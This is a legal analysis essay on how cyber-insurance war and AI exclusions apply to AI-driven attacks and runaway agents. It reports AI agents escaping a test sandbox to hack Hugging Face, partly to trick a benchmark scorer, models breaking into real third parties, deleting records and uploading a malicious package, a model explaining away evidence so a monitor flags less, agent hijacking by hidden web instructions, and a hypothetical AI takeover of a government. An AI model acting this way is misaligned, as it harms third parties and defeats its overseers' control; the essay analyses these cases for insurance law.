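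On 5 December 2026 the FBI issued a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks*. It covers attacks since at least October that used ARTEX and similar frameworks against organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI described how to recognize ARTEX's traffic and listed internet addresses that attackers had used. It also warned that attackers may fake the labels in their traffic and that an address may later pass to a harmless user, so investigators should look for other evidence before relying on an address.

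Microsoft nevertheless used addresses to identify the group behind a large attack in October on customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that addresses ConnectWise had published matched ones Microsoft had seen while investigating Storm-0940. This is better evidence than the FBI's warning might suggest, because the matches were recent and Microsoft had been following the group's attacks since September. But it only connects the attack to Storm-0940, and an insurer would still have to connect Storm-0940 to the Chinese state.

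Official accounts of the damage can be unreliable too. One copy of the FBI's November alert describes the ConnectWise attack as "access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning customers' separate accounts. The copy published on 19 November in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) has "attempted sign-ins" instead. An insurer that had to prove a "major detrimental impact" on a country would need to establish which wording was correct.

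### Can one person pass for a state?

Jake Bernardes, head of information security at Gambit Security, argues in *AI Lets One Attacker Look Like A Nation-State* (Hinton, 2026) that AI agents can copy the methods of known hacking groups, so someone in a Milwaukee basement can look exactly like a Russian-sponsored attacker. His company's research supports part of this. One operator with little hacking skill started 105 attack projects against online retailers in six days and broke into at least 27 companies, at a cost of about $25 in AI scans for each.

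Investigators might once have taken an operation of that size for the work of a large team. But the case also counts against Bernardes's stronger claim, because Gambit still concluded that the attacker was one unskilled, Chinese-speaking operator, who stole payment card data. An attacker who copies a group's published methods does not gain the group's servers, its unpublished malware or its years of interest in the same targets. Evidence about infrastructure and motive has therefore lost less of its value than evidence about ability, which has lost much of it.

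Apparent motive can be misleading as well. Destruction with no serious attempt to collect a ransom was one reason to suspect a state in the NotPetya and Stryker attacks. At one of the retailers, the cleanup deleted 180 database tables, backups included, and an investigator who saw only the missing tables might have suspected sabotage.

AI also makes it harder to prove attribution by elimination, because possible attackers now include unskilled people who can afford an AI subscription.

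### The records that AI leaves

An attacker who uses AI may leave better evidence than one who relies on malware. Malware seldom contains its author's reasons, but an AI agent works from written instructions, which can show who chose the targets and why. The company that runs the model may have the user's payment details and IP addresses. Anthropic could see activity against about 30 targets, whereas each victim could see only its own network.

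The attacks on South Korean banks and lenders in late September and early October 2026 show how much an attacker's AI session records can reveal. The attacker used ARTEX and took personal information on about 67,000 people, by the FBI's count. *Hours To Break In, Months To Blocklist* (Hinton, 2026) reports that South Korea's financial regulator traced the attacks to 28 addresses in 12 countries. Those addresses would not identify anyone, but the security firm CrowdStrike found the attacker's AI session histories in folders left open on the internet. In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's résumé that described the results of the hacking. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reported that the request gave an age, an education, a Telegram account and a city in Guangdong province.

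CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but said it could not definitively identify anyone. It had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker and likely wanted money. A day later, the police were still examining whether an individual or an organized group was responsible (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). If a bank's insurer blamed the Chinese state, the résumé would be strong evidence against that claim, because an intelligence officer would be unlikely to advertise the operation to employers. But the résumé could also be false or planted.

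There are several ways for an attacker to avoid leaving useful records with an AI company:

- Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download and run on their own computers, so no company sees the instructions. An article in Lawfare described them as now extremely useful for organizing attacks.
- A reseller can stand between the user and the company. CrowdStrike believed the attacker in the Korean case had probably reached a Chinese model, DeepSeek, through one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). DeepSeek's records might then show only the reseller's account.
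- A stolen account has somebody else's name on it. The records would point to the victim of the theft, who might live in a different country from the attacker.

Even a genuine name does not show who the user works for.

### Who can demand the records

The police have the strongest powers to get this evidence, and in the United States they can use a warrant to obtain what a suspect typed into an AI system. An insurer fighting a claim can subpoena account details, but the AI company may refuse to hand over the conversations under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that protects messages held by service providers. American courts have generally not let civil litigants use subpoenas to get messages from email and social media companies, but they have not settled whether the Act covers conversations with an AI model. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give news publishers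 20 million anonymized chat logs, but the publishers were suing OpenAI itself, whereas an insurer would usually be seeking records from a company that has no part in the dispute.

English courts can order an innocent third party who has become involved in wrongdoing to reveal the wrongdoer's identity. If the records are in California, a party to an English lawsuit can ask a US federal court to order their disclosure. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that this procedure does not cover private arbitration abroad, so it is unavailable for a private arbitration in London, and insurance policies often require arbitration. Records in China are harder to get because Chinese law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval.

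Insurers may find it easiest to get an AI company's findings from the policyholder. Anthropic shared information with affected organizations "where appropriate" in 2025, and most policies require the policyholder to cooperate with the insurer's investigation. A victim that received such findings would probably have to pass them on, even if they implicated a state and the victim lost its cover as a result.

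### Proving that AI caused the loss

Businesses in Allianz's annual survey rank AI as their second biggest risk, yet it does not make the top 20 in insurance claims data. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the insurer's explanation, published in November 2026, that most AI losses are recorded as cyber, directors' and officers' or product liability claims, and that most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in them. Allianz has an interest in the subject because it is building a framework to track such claims. Its explanation is still plausible, because claims departments record the policy that pays, and until recently few policies mentioned AI.

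Allianz sorts AI losses into four types. An insurer with an AI exclusion would have to prove something different for each.

| Type of loss | Example | What the insurer would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A truck crash in which a driver-assist system allegedly missed a vehicle in its blind spot | The system missed the vehicle, and this contributed to the crash |
| AI-related | Investors sue a company for exaggerating its use of AI | A lawsuit about misleading statements falls within an exclusion for AI |
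| AI-accelerated | A fake video call cost the engineering firm Arup £20 million in 2024 | AI generated the video |
| AI-dependency | An outage stopped a retailer's supply chain platform, on which it ran AI forecasting and warehouse systems | Reliance on AI made the loss larger, and by how much |

The insurer would also have to show that the technology met the policy's definition of AI. The Insurance Services Office's optional exclusions apply only to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. After a crash like the one in the table, the insurer might need an engineer to explain what kind of model the truck used. The exclusion might well not apply.

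Undocumented use is probably the biggest obstacle to proving that AI caused a loss. Allianz found that employees often use public AI tools, or AI features built into other software, without approval. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to check a calculation for a beam, and the beam later fails. The drawings would show a wrong number but not where it came from. Even if the engineer admits using the chatbot, the insurer still has to show that the error was in the chatbot's answer and not in the figures the engineer typed. Repeating the question would prove little, because models can give different answers each time and companies often replace them.

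Insurers can demand emails and software logs in a lawsuit, and a court may draw an unfavorable inference if a policyholder destroyed records once it expected a dispute. But a company that never kept records has not destroyed any, so an AI exclusion gives policyholders a reason to document less. They also have a strong reason to document more, since the same records may be their best defense when a customer accuses them of negligence. Companies also face a risk when they apply for cover, because few of them know every AI tool their staff use, according to Bernardes. An honest answer on the application may therefore be wrong, and the insurer may later use it to contest the policy.

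The speed of an attack is mostly evidence of automation rather than of AI. The ConnectWise attackers made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which ordinary scripts could do long before AI agents existed. When the security company Arkose Labs ran ARTEX 17 times against a site it protects, it used behavior and network signals to catch the sessions that reached its scoring system, but nothing in the browser identified ARTEX. Anthropic could show that a model was acting largely on its own because it had the model's records, but an insurer with only the victim's logs might not be able to.

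### Which side the doubt helps

The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, so doubt about whether a state directed an attack, or whether AI caused a loss, usually helps the policyholder. But an AI exclusion could apply under every realistic account of what happened, as the war exclusion did in the Nord Stream case, and then the doubt wouldn't help. For example, a company that answers all its customers' questions with a chatbot could hardly argue that a person might have given the wrong answer.

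Unclear evidence favors the insurer when the policyholder has to prove what kind of event caused the loss. Suppose either an intruder or a company's own AI agent deleted the company's records. If its cyber policy pays only for unauthorized access and the logs don't show which one did it, the company has not proved its claim. A policy that also covers accidental system failures would pay in either case.

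To claim on insurance sold specifically for AI errors, the policyholder has to prove that AI made the error. A company might have that cover as well as a general liability policy that excludes AI. Disputes under the two policies could go to different courts or arbitrators, with different evidence. One might decide that AI probably caused the loss and apply the exclusion, while the other decides that the company has not proved that AI caused it. The company would then lose under both policies, even though it had paid for cover whether or not AI caused the loss.

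## Losses caused by an AI system that nobody directed

An AI agent can break into a company's systems or delete its records without anybody telling it to. The exclusions for state cyberattacks do not seem to apply to such a loss. Under the Lloyd's Market Association's LMA5567A, a cyber operation must be carried out by a state or by somebody it directs or controls. An AI agent is not a state, so if no government directed or controlled it, there was no cyber operation, and the two limbs of the clause that depend on one cannot apply. The remaining limb requires a war.

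That reasoning works well when a private company runs the agent, but it is less certain when a government runs the agent, steals it or takes it over. Even where the reasoning holds, the policyholder must still show that the loss falls within the insuring clause, and many insuring clauses assume an attacker.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, in more than 17,000 recorded events, and had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which AI model the system used. At that point an insurer could reasonably have suspected a criminal gang or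 a foreign intelligence service.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string, and it had reduced the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were meant to work separately and offline, but they found flaws in a server that supplied software packages, left messages for one another on it, and used it to reach the internet. Between 10 and 12 July they used exposed passwords and two previously unknown flaws to take control of several clusters of Hugging Face's servers.

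OpenAI let outside investigators spend six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary of the investigation that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents joined most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The attack did not raise their scores because the scorer did not make the check they were worried about.

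Nobody has found any sign that a government was involved, so an insurer could not use a state cyberattack exclusion to refuse a claim for the break-in.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. In each test the model had to find a secret string on a fictional target's machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

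- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it recognized that they were real.
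- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after it could not abort its task.

Each model worked alone and pursued its assigned exercise. Nothing in the assessment points to a state.

People had told these models, and OpenAI's, to hack something, but nobody had told them to hack these victims. That difference does not matter to the war exclusion when the developer is a private company, because neither the instructions nor the hacking that went beyond them came from a state. It would matter if a government had run the test.

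### When a government runs the agent

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some safeguards off and other AI models simulating the outside world. Hinton's *GPT-6 Astra Asked Permission* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test. The institute then took the ten scenarios in which the model had strayed most and added a line that put anything not listed out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

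Those attacks were simulated. If one of the last four had reached the real internet and damaged a software company's customers, an insurer would say that the British state had used a computer, since the institute ran the model, and that a state is responsible for its officials' actions even when they disobey orders. The policyholder would reply that the definition requires a purpose, because it applies to a state's use of a computer "to" disrupt a system or to copy or destroy information. The institute was using its computer to measure a model that it had told to leave outsiders alone.

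The insurer could answer that the test was itself an exercise in breaking into a computer, and that the LMA definition does not require the target to belong to anybody else, so there was already a cyber operation before the model escaped. This reading is clever but unattractive, because it would turn every government security exercise into a cyber operation. It would also fail under Munich Re's wording, which requires an effect on information in a system "of or in another sovereign state". The policyholder probably has the better argument.

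The result changes if the government sends the agent against a real target. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes an intrusion at an Australian energy utility in June, in which an AI system helping the intruder knocked a firewall offline. The intruder wanted access, and nobody told the system to cause an outage. If the intruder had worked for a foreign state that was after the utility's data, the break-in would already have been a cyber operation and the outage would have arisen from it. The fact that an agent exceeded its instructions therefore helps the policyholder only if those instructions were harmless to outsiders.

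It also does not help the policyholder that an agent made most of the decisions. Sellers reports in *Autonomous AI hit on Taiwan linked to China* that suspected Chinese hackers ran up to eight agents inside Taiwanese government systems in early July. Over four days the agents worked largely on their own, took more than 2,500 personnel records and spread into at least seven energy companies. No government has formally said who was responsible. If a state was, it should not matter whether a person or the software chose which companies to enter. LMA5567A would still exclude the loss only if the operation was part of a war or did major harm to a country.

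### Stolen models, directed laboratories and hijacked agents

A state that steals an AI model and attacks somebody with it is using a computer, whoever built the model. The case is harder if the state's copy leaks and criminals use it. NotPetya spread partly through a tool widely believed to have leaked from the US National Security Agency, and nobody treats the attack as American for that reason. An insurer might argue that the criminals' damage arose from the original theft, which was a cyber operation because the state copied information. But the war limb of LMA5567A excludes loss "directly or indirectly" arising from a war, while the limbs on cyber operations just say "arising from". A policyholder can argue that the drafters therefore wanted a closer connection for cyber operations.

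A government can fund a private laboratory, license it, inspect it or require it to test its models. None of this is enough to attribute the laboratory's actions to the government, because the clause depends on who directed or controlled the use of the computer, and a government can regulate a company without directing what it does on a particular day. But if a defence ministry hired the laboratory to break into foreign networks and approved the targets, the laboratory would be a contractor and its attacks would count as the ministry's.

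An intermediate case is a national AI program in which a ministry provides the funding, keeps officials on site and can halt the work, but lets the staff run the experiments. If an agent escaped from one of those experiments, the strict test from the contras case would favor the policyholder, since it requires effective control of the specific operation. The looser test, overall control, would give the insurer a stronger argument, but international judges developed it for organized military groups, which an AI laboratory does not much resemble.

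A state might also hijack somebody else's agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. If the agent then sent its owner's data abroad, the state would have controlled the use of the computer, and the owner's innocence would not matter. But the insurer would find the state's role hard to prove. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent hesitated over running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, and another wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. If a foreign intelligence service had planted that message, the insurer would have to show that the message made a difference, even though hundreds of agents were trying to break in without the service's direction.

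### Can an AI system act maliciously?

A policy may not cover a loss even if no exclusion applies. For example, Merck's cover for computer failures without physical damage required "a malicious act directed at the NAMED INSURED", as quoted by the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division. The court did not have to interpret this phrase, because the insurers were relying on the war exclusion. Merck could also rely on its cover for corrupted data, but a victim of an AI agent might have only cover that requires a malicious act directed at the insured.

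English law seems to require something close to ill will for an act to count as malicious. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court considered a ship that Venezuelan authorities had detained after smugglers strapped cocaine to its hull. The owners claimed under a policy covering loss caused by anybody "acting maliciously". The court thought the smugglers had not acted maliciously, because they did not wish to harm the ship and its detention was only a side effect of their plan. The case of OpenAI's agents looks similar. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co sees no evidence of malicious intent in the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive took the same view, according to Insurance Business' *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*. The cyber insurer Trium wrote in *When an AI model went rogue* that the AI "wasn't being malicious".

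American courts may be more generous to policyholders. In disputes about vandalism they have often inferred malice from a deliberate wrongful act, without proof of spite, and they read insuring clauses broadly. Under that approach the agents' records would help Hugging Face, because one agent wrote that attacking the company was "arguably unauthorized" and that the goal was a solution. An insurer would reply that malice is a state of mind, that software has no state of mind, and that the people who ran the test were careless at worst.

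A court that looked for malice in what a model wrote would be relying on doubtful evidence. The model Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were not. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) reports that a monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50 percent when it saw only the actions. Two judges could differ just as widely about the same conduct if only one gave weight to the model's explanations.

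The words "directed at" cause separate problems. The agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold what they were looking for, so their attack was directed at it. Opus 4.7 also chose its victim, though on the basis of a shared name. But nobody chose the fifteen systems that installed the package from PyPI, and only the vendor whose credentials leaked became a target afterwards. A runaway agent could damage software used by thousands of companies without directing anything at any of them. This requirement therefore removes cover most clearly when an accident is widespread.

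### What current cyber policies cover

Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) reports that cyber policies more often refer to a "security failure", "unauthorized access" or a "network interruption". Whether these terms cover an AI agent's actions is open to dispute. Rosanes argues in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most policies require an unauthorized human actor, or malicious code that a human deployed, and that the Hugging Face break-in does not clearly meet either condition. Sellers, more cautiously, reports that a number of policy forms define a hacker as a person. Tim Johnson, an insurance lawyer whom Sellers quotes, thinks the ambiguity could favor either the insurer or the policyholder.

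Rosanes's worry seems overstated for a victim in Hugging Face's position. The agents used other people's credentials and previously unknown flaws to enter servers, which is unauthorized access in any ordinary sense. Even if the policy requires access by a person, that term often includes companies, and a court could treat OpenAI as having entered through its own software. Hugging Face has not disclosed any claim, so the point remains untested.

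The case for cover is weaker when a company's own agent does the damage, because the agent may already have permission to enter the system and so does not need to break in. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production databases in April 2026. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) quotes Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla AI sells insurance for AI errors, as saying the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use".

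Many cyber policies partly fill this gap by covering system failure, which usually means an unintentional and unplanned interruption of the company's computers. This cover does not require an attacker, but insurers often set a lower limit for it. The table compares how the various insuring clauses would probably apply.

| Insuring clause | Outside agents break in and copy data | A company's own agent deletes its databases |
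|---|---|---|
| All risks of damage, including corrupted data | Copying alone may not be damage | Probably covered |
| Malicious act directed at the policyholder | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| Unauthorized access | Probably covered | Probably not covered, unless the agent exceeded its permissions |
| System failure | Not covered unless systems stop working | Probably covered for the interruption |

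An agent may also make a bad decision while acting within the authority its owner gave it. If a purchasing agent with full authority buys ten times too much stock, no computer has failed and nobody has gained improper access. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may treat such losses as outside cyber insurance, and Morgan Lewis suggests they look more like operational or professional liability losses. Professional liability insurance would help only if the decision harmed a customer, so a company that harmed only itself might have no cover.

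Claims Journal found that most insurers are clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. Serene Davis, who runs QBE's cyber business, said that cyber policies still cover losses when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. In September, Beazley launched what it calls a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). These steps mainly help victims of attacks. Claims Journal also reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many companies at once. A runaway agent could cause such an event, and the exclusion would apply whether or not a state was involved.

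### If an AI system took over a government

War exclusions have always dealt with people who seize power, which leaves open whether they apply when AI systems do. Suppose that the AI systems running a government's payments, records and messages lock out their supervisors and issue orders in ministers' names. Officials obey because the orders look genuine. Banks freeze accounts, and foreign companies lose hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody fires a shot for three weeks. Then part of the army tries to retake the data centers and fights police units that still believe the orders are genuine.

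LMA5567A's definition of war includes "usurpation of power", which seems to describe these events exactly, but only where it involves "armed conflict involving physical force". The war limb would therefore not apply to losses in the first three weeks, before the fighting began. After that, it would exclude losses that arose "directly or indirectly" from the fighting. The insurer and policyholder could still dispute whether it excluded losses from accounts that banks had frozen earlier and kept frozen because of the fighting.

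Older exclusions are less clear. The one in the Agent Orange case, which resembles the NMA464 wording still in many cyber policies, lists "military or usurped power" as a separate cause and does not mention armed conflict. Its meaning depends on old cases. In 1767, after a mob rioting over food prices destroyed a malthouse in Norwich, an English court confined usurped power to a foreign invasion or an armed rebellion that takes over government and enforces its own laws. In 1919 the English Court of Appeal said the phrase meant more than an unorganized rabble and probably required an organized body whose leaders had some authority. The Second Circuit held in the Pan Am case that a usurped power must be at least a de facto government.

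An insurer would rely on the de facto test. The AI system controls the treasury and gives orders that officials carry out, so it governs in practice far more than the PFLP or Hamas did. The American definition of war refers to "entities that constitute governments", which does not obviously exclude a machine. The word "usurped" also fits a ruler who pretends to be the rightful government.

The policyholder would rely on the Norwich case, which required an armed force, and on the Holiday Inns ruling, under which a de facto government makes a rival claim to sovereignty. This system makes no such claim, since it works only as long as people believe that the ministers are in charge. The policyholder could add that an insurrection requires an intention to overthrow the government. A system might seize a treasury merely to finish some task, with no political aim, much as OpenAI's agents gained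 full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters while trying to cheat on a test. Before the fighting starts, the policyholder probably has the better case, even under the older wording.

The insurer could also argue under LMA5567A that the central bank is still an organ of the state, so when it freezes accounts through its computers, a state is using a computer to deny access to information. The clause does not require the impacted state to be different from the state behind the operation. If a court agreed, the exclusion would remove cover for losses inside the country, though the exception for computers elsewhere would still protect foreign companies' systems. The policyholder would answer that neither a person nor a program that forges a minister's signature acts for the ministry. That seems right, at least until the officials learn that the program is giving the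 orders and continue to obey.

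## Losses with several causes and several exclusions

A state can start a loss that an AI system at an uninvolved company then makes much worse. Suppose a country at war releases malicious code against its enemy's electricity companies, and the code also reaches a food manufacturer in a neutral country through an ordinary software update. It damages the computers at one of the manufacturer's ten factories. While trying to repair them, the manufacturer's AI maintenance agent, which no government directed, copies infected files to the other nine factories and deletes the company's backups to make room. The damage costs $6 million at the first factory and $24 million at the other nine, and the company spends another $10 million recreating records it could have restored from the backups.

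Suppose also that the insurer can prove everything it needs to about the state. It would argue that the state caused the whole $40 million loss. The manufacturer would argue that the state caused only the first $6 million and that its own agent's mistakes caused the rest, which its cyber policy covers as a system failure. Courts have general rules for losses with several causes, but insurers can replace them by wording an exclusion differently. If an insurer cannot rely on the war exclusion, another exclusion may still apply.

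### Which cause counts

An insurer is normally liable only for a loss that an insured event proximately caused. English courts treat the most effective cause as the proximate one, even if another event came later. The House of Lords settled this in 1918 in a case about the Ikaria, a ship that a German submarine torpedoed near Le Havre. She reached the port, but a gale drove her against the quay. The port authorities feared that she would sink there and moved her to another berth, where she grounded at each low tide and eventually sank. Her owners' policy covered the perils of the sea and excluded the consequences of hostilities. The owners argued that the sea had caused the loss, but the Lords held that the torpedo was the proximate cause because the ship had never escaped the danger it created, so the exclusion applied.

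Like the port authorities, the manufacturer's AI agent dealt badly with an emergency that somebody else had created. An English court would probably attribute the $24 million of damage at the other factories to the state. It is less clear whether the court would do the same with the $10 million. If the agent had deleted the backups in a routine clear-out that it had scheduled weeks earlier, the $10 million would have a cause independent of the state.

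English courts accept that a loss can have two proximate causes of roughly equal weight. If the policy covers one of them, the insurer pays when the policy does not mention the other, but not when it excludes the other. The Court of Appeal laid down the rule on exclusions in 1973, after fire destroyed a Plasticine factory. A contractor had installed unsuitable plastic pipe, and somebody had left the heating on overnight, unattended. The contractor's liability policy excluded damage caused by the goods it supplied. The judges thought the pipe was the main cause, but said the exclusion would have defeated the claim even if leaving the heating on had been an equal cause.

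In 2023 the Court of Appeal applied the same rule to a war exclusion. Builders in Exeter had found a German bomb dropped in 1942, and a disposal team blew it up, damaging university buildings. The university argued that the decision to detonate the bomb had caused the damage. The court held that dropping the bomb was at least an equal cause, so the exclusion for loss "occasioned by war" applied. This precedent is discouraging for the manufacturer, because if a bomb can still be a proximate cause after 79 years in the ground, malicious code that an AI agent copies within minutes can be one too.

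American law varies by state. Many courts look for the predominant cause, called the "efficient proximate cause", but some favor the policyholder when a covered cause and an excluded one combine. In a 1973 California case, a man had filed the trigger of his pistol to make it fire more easily. He then drove over rough ground while hunting, and the gun went off and injured a passenger. His home policy excluded injuries arising from the use of a vehicle, but the state's supreme court made the insurer pay because filing the trigger was an independent cause that the policy covered. Florida's supreme court took a similar approach in 2016 to a house damaged by both storms and bad construction.

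New Jersey's courts have held that an insurer must pay if a covered cause either starts or ends the sequence of events leading to the loss. The manufacturer's agent acted last, so that rule would help the manufacturer. In Texas, the policyholder recovers only the share of the loss that a covered cause produced, and must prove the size of that share. The manufacturer might therefore recover nothing in London, $34 million in New Jersey, and in Texas only what it could prove the agent alone had caused.

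### When war is only the background

A war can put people in danger without being the legal cause of their loss. In 1918 the Napoli, an Italian merchant ship sailing at night in a naval convoy, collided with another ship and sank. In Queen Insurance v. Globe & Rutgers, a dispute over war-risk insurance, the Second Circuit held in 1922 that the collision was an ordinary accident at sea, even though the ship was sailing without lights only because of the war. The US Supreme Court agreed in 1924. Justice Holmes wrote that courts interpreting such policies should generally stop their inquiries with "the cause nearest to the loss".

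The cargo owners or their insurers wanted war cover to apply to that loss, so the narrow reading reduced what the war insurer owed. Reading an exclusion just as narrowly protects the policyholder, and the New Jersey court used the case that way in the Merck litigation.

An English case from 1916 shows how much an exclusion's wording matters. A train killed an army officer who was visiting guards along a railway. His accident policy excluded death "directly or indirectly" caused by war. The judge held that the word "indirectly" reached beyond proximate causes, so the exclusion applied even though the death was as much an accident as the collision between the ships.

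These cases matter for AI systems that make mistakes while their owners are preparing for an attack. Suppose that the manufacturer, alarmed by the war, tells its security agent to isolate anything suspicious, and the agent mistakes a routine update for an attack and shuts down the factories. No state has interfered with the company's computers. Under the convoy case, the war is only the background to the loss. But the Lloyd's Market Association's LMA5567A excludes loss "directly or indirectly arising from" a war, and an English judge held in the Nord Stream case that a "noticeable" contribution was enough under similar wording. The company could not reply, as a hacked company could, that the clause deals separately with cyberattacks, because there was no cyberattack. Its best argument would be that the agent would have made the same mistake under its peacetime instructions.

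### "Arising from" and "that part"

For cyber operations, LMA5567A omits "directly or indirectly" and uses only "arising from". The 2021 version, as published by the Lloyd's Market Association, excluded loss "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through or in consequence of" either war or a cyber operation. The Nord Stream policies used almost the same phrase, so an English court would probably have asked only whether the state's attack contributed noticeably to the loss. The manufacturer would then have lost the whole $40 million. The 2021 version also applied to any cyber operation "in the course of war", which might include one that merely happened during a war.

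Dropping "indirectly" should restore the ordinary rule of proximate cause, at least in England. The change would have less effect in the United States, where many courts read the similar phrase "arising out of" as requiring little more than some causal link, although some read it more strictly when it appears in an exclusion.

The 2023 version also removes only "that part of any loss" that falls within the exclusion. The insurer has the burden of proving the exclusion, so it presumably has to show how much of the loss is excluded. It could easily do this for the $6 million, but probably not for the $10 million if the agent deleted the backups for an unrelated reason.

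The words are less helpful for the $24 million, because the state's code and the agent's mistake together caused all of it. The manufacturer could argue that the phrase "that part" replaces the all-or-nothing English rule with a sharing of the loss. The insurer would answer that the phrase separates losses with different causes and does not divide one loss between two causes. The insurer's reading is more natural.

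If the attack was not part of a war, the insurer would have to rely on the exclusion for attacks that harm a country, and the manufacturer would have a much stronger claim. The exception for computers outside the impacted state preserves cover for a cyber operation's "direct or indirect effect" on those computers. All ten factories are in a neutral country, so it would not matter that an AI agent had spread the code to nine of them.

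The agent might also pass the code on to another company, such as a supermarket chain that buys from the manufacturer. If the agent only forwarded an infected file, the chain's loss would still arise from the state's operation, much as NotPetya's automatic spread did not turn it into separate attacks. But if the agent rewrote the code so that it ran on a system where it would otherwise have been harmless, the chain would have a good argument that the state's operation did not cause its loss.

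### Clauses that apply whatever else contributed

Insurers can avoid most of these arguments by adding words that make other causes irrelevant. American property insurers widely adopted such wording in the 1980s, after rulings like the one about the pistol. PropertyCasualty360's *FP 10 20 06 25 Cyber Incident Exclusion Analysis* (2025) describes an American farm property form that excludes loss caused by a cyber incident "regardless of any other cause or event that contributes concurrently or in any sequence". If a hacker disables a barn's ventilation and a storm then cuts the backup power, the insurer can refuse to pay for the damage even though the policy covers storms.

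Most American states enforce this wording. Washington and California are among the exceptions, because their courts do not let an insurer contract out of the rule that it must pay when a covered peril is the efficient proximate cause. In 2009, Mississippi's supreme court limited the wording's effect in a case about a house damaged by wind and flood during Hurricane Katrina. It held that a flood exclusion with this wording did not remove cover for damage the wind had already done. By the same reasoning, if the manufacturer's agent had destroyed records on Monday and the state's code had arrived on Tuesday, the exclusion would not remove cover for Monday's loss.

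LMA5567A does not contain these words, but the standard cyber exclusions in London property policies do.

### Cyber exclusions in property policies

A 2019 Lloyd's bulletin by Dunn, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*, required property policies starting from 1 January 2020 to be clear about whether they covered cyber losses. In November 2019 the Lloyd's Market Association issued two exclusions, LMA5400 and LMA5401, which Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (2020) quotes at length. The Association's *Cyber Clauses* (2026) still lists both as model clauses.

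Both exclude loss "directly or indirectly caused by, contributed to by, resulting from" either of two things, again regardless of any other cause:

- A "Cyber Act" is an "unauthorised, malicious or criminal act" involving a computer system.
- A "Cyber Incident" is an error, an omission or a failure involving a computer system.

LMA5401 restores none of the cover it excludes. LMA5400, the *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement*, restores cover for a fire or explosion that "directly results from a Cyber Incident", unless a Cyber Act contributed to the incident. Suppose an AI agent mistakenly shuts off the cooling in one of the manufacturer's factories and an oven catches fire. Under LMA5400, the property insurer pays if the agent's mistake was the only computer problem. If the agent made the mistake while responding to the state's malicious code, the insurer owes nothing and need not prove that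 a state wrote the code. Some cyber policies exclude physical damage, so the manufacturer might then have no cover for the fire at all.

A Cyber Act need only be one of "unauthorised, malicious or criminal", so an AI agent that breaks in from outside could commit one without malice, if a court accepts that software can commit an act. A fire it caused would then be uninsured under LMA5400, while a fire caused by the company's own agent, acting within its permissions, would be insured.

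If an insured peril destroys a computer, LMA5400 covers the hardware and the cost of copying data from a backup, but not the cost of recreating lost data. The manufacturer could not recover its $10 million this way. If Merck's property policy had contained either clause, most of its NotPetya claim would also have failed, because the attack was malicious whether or not Russia was responsible.

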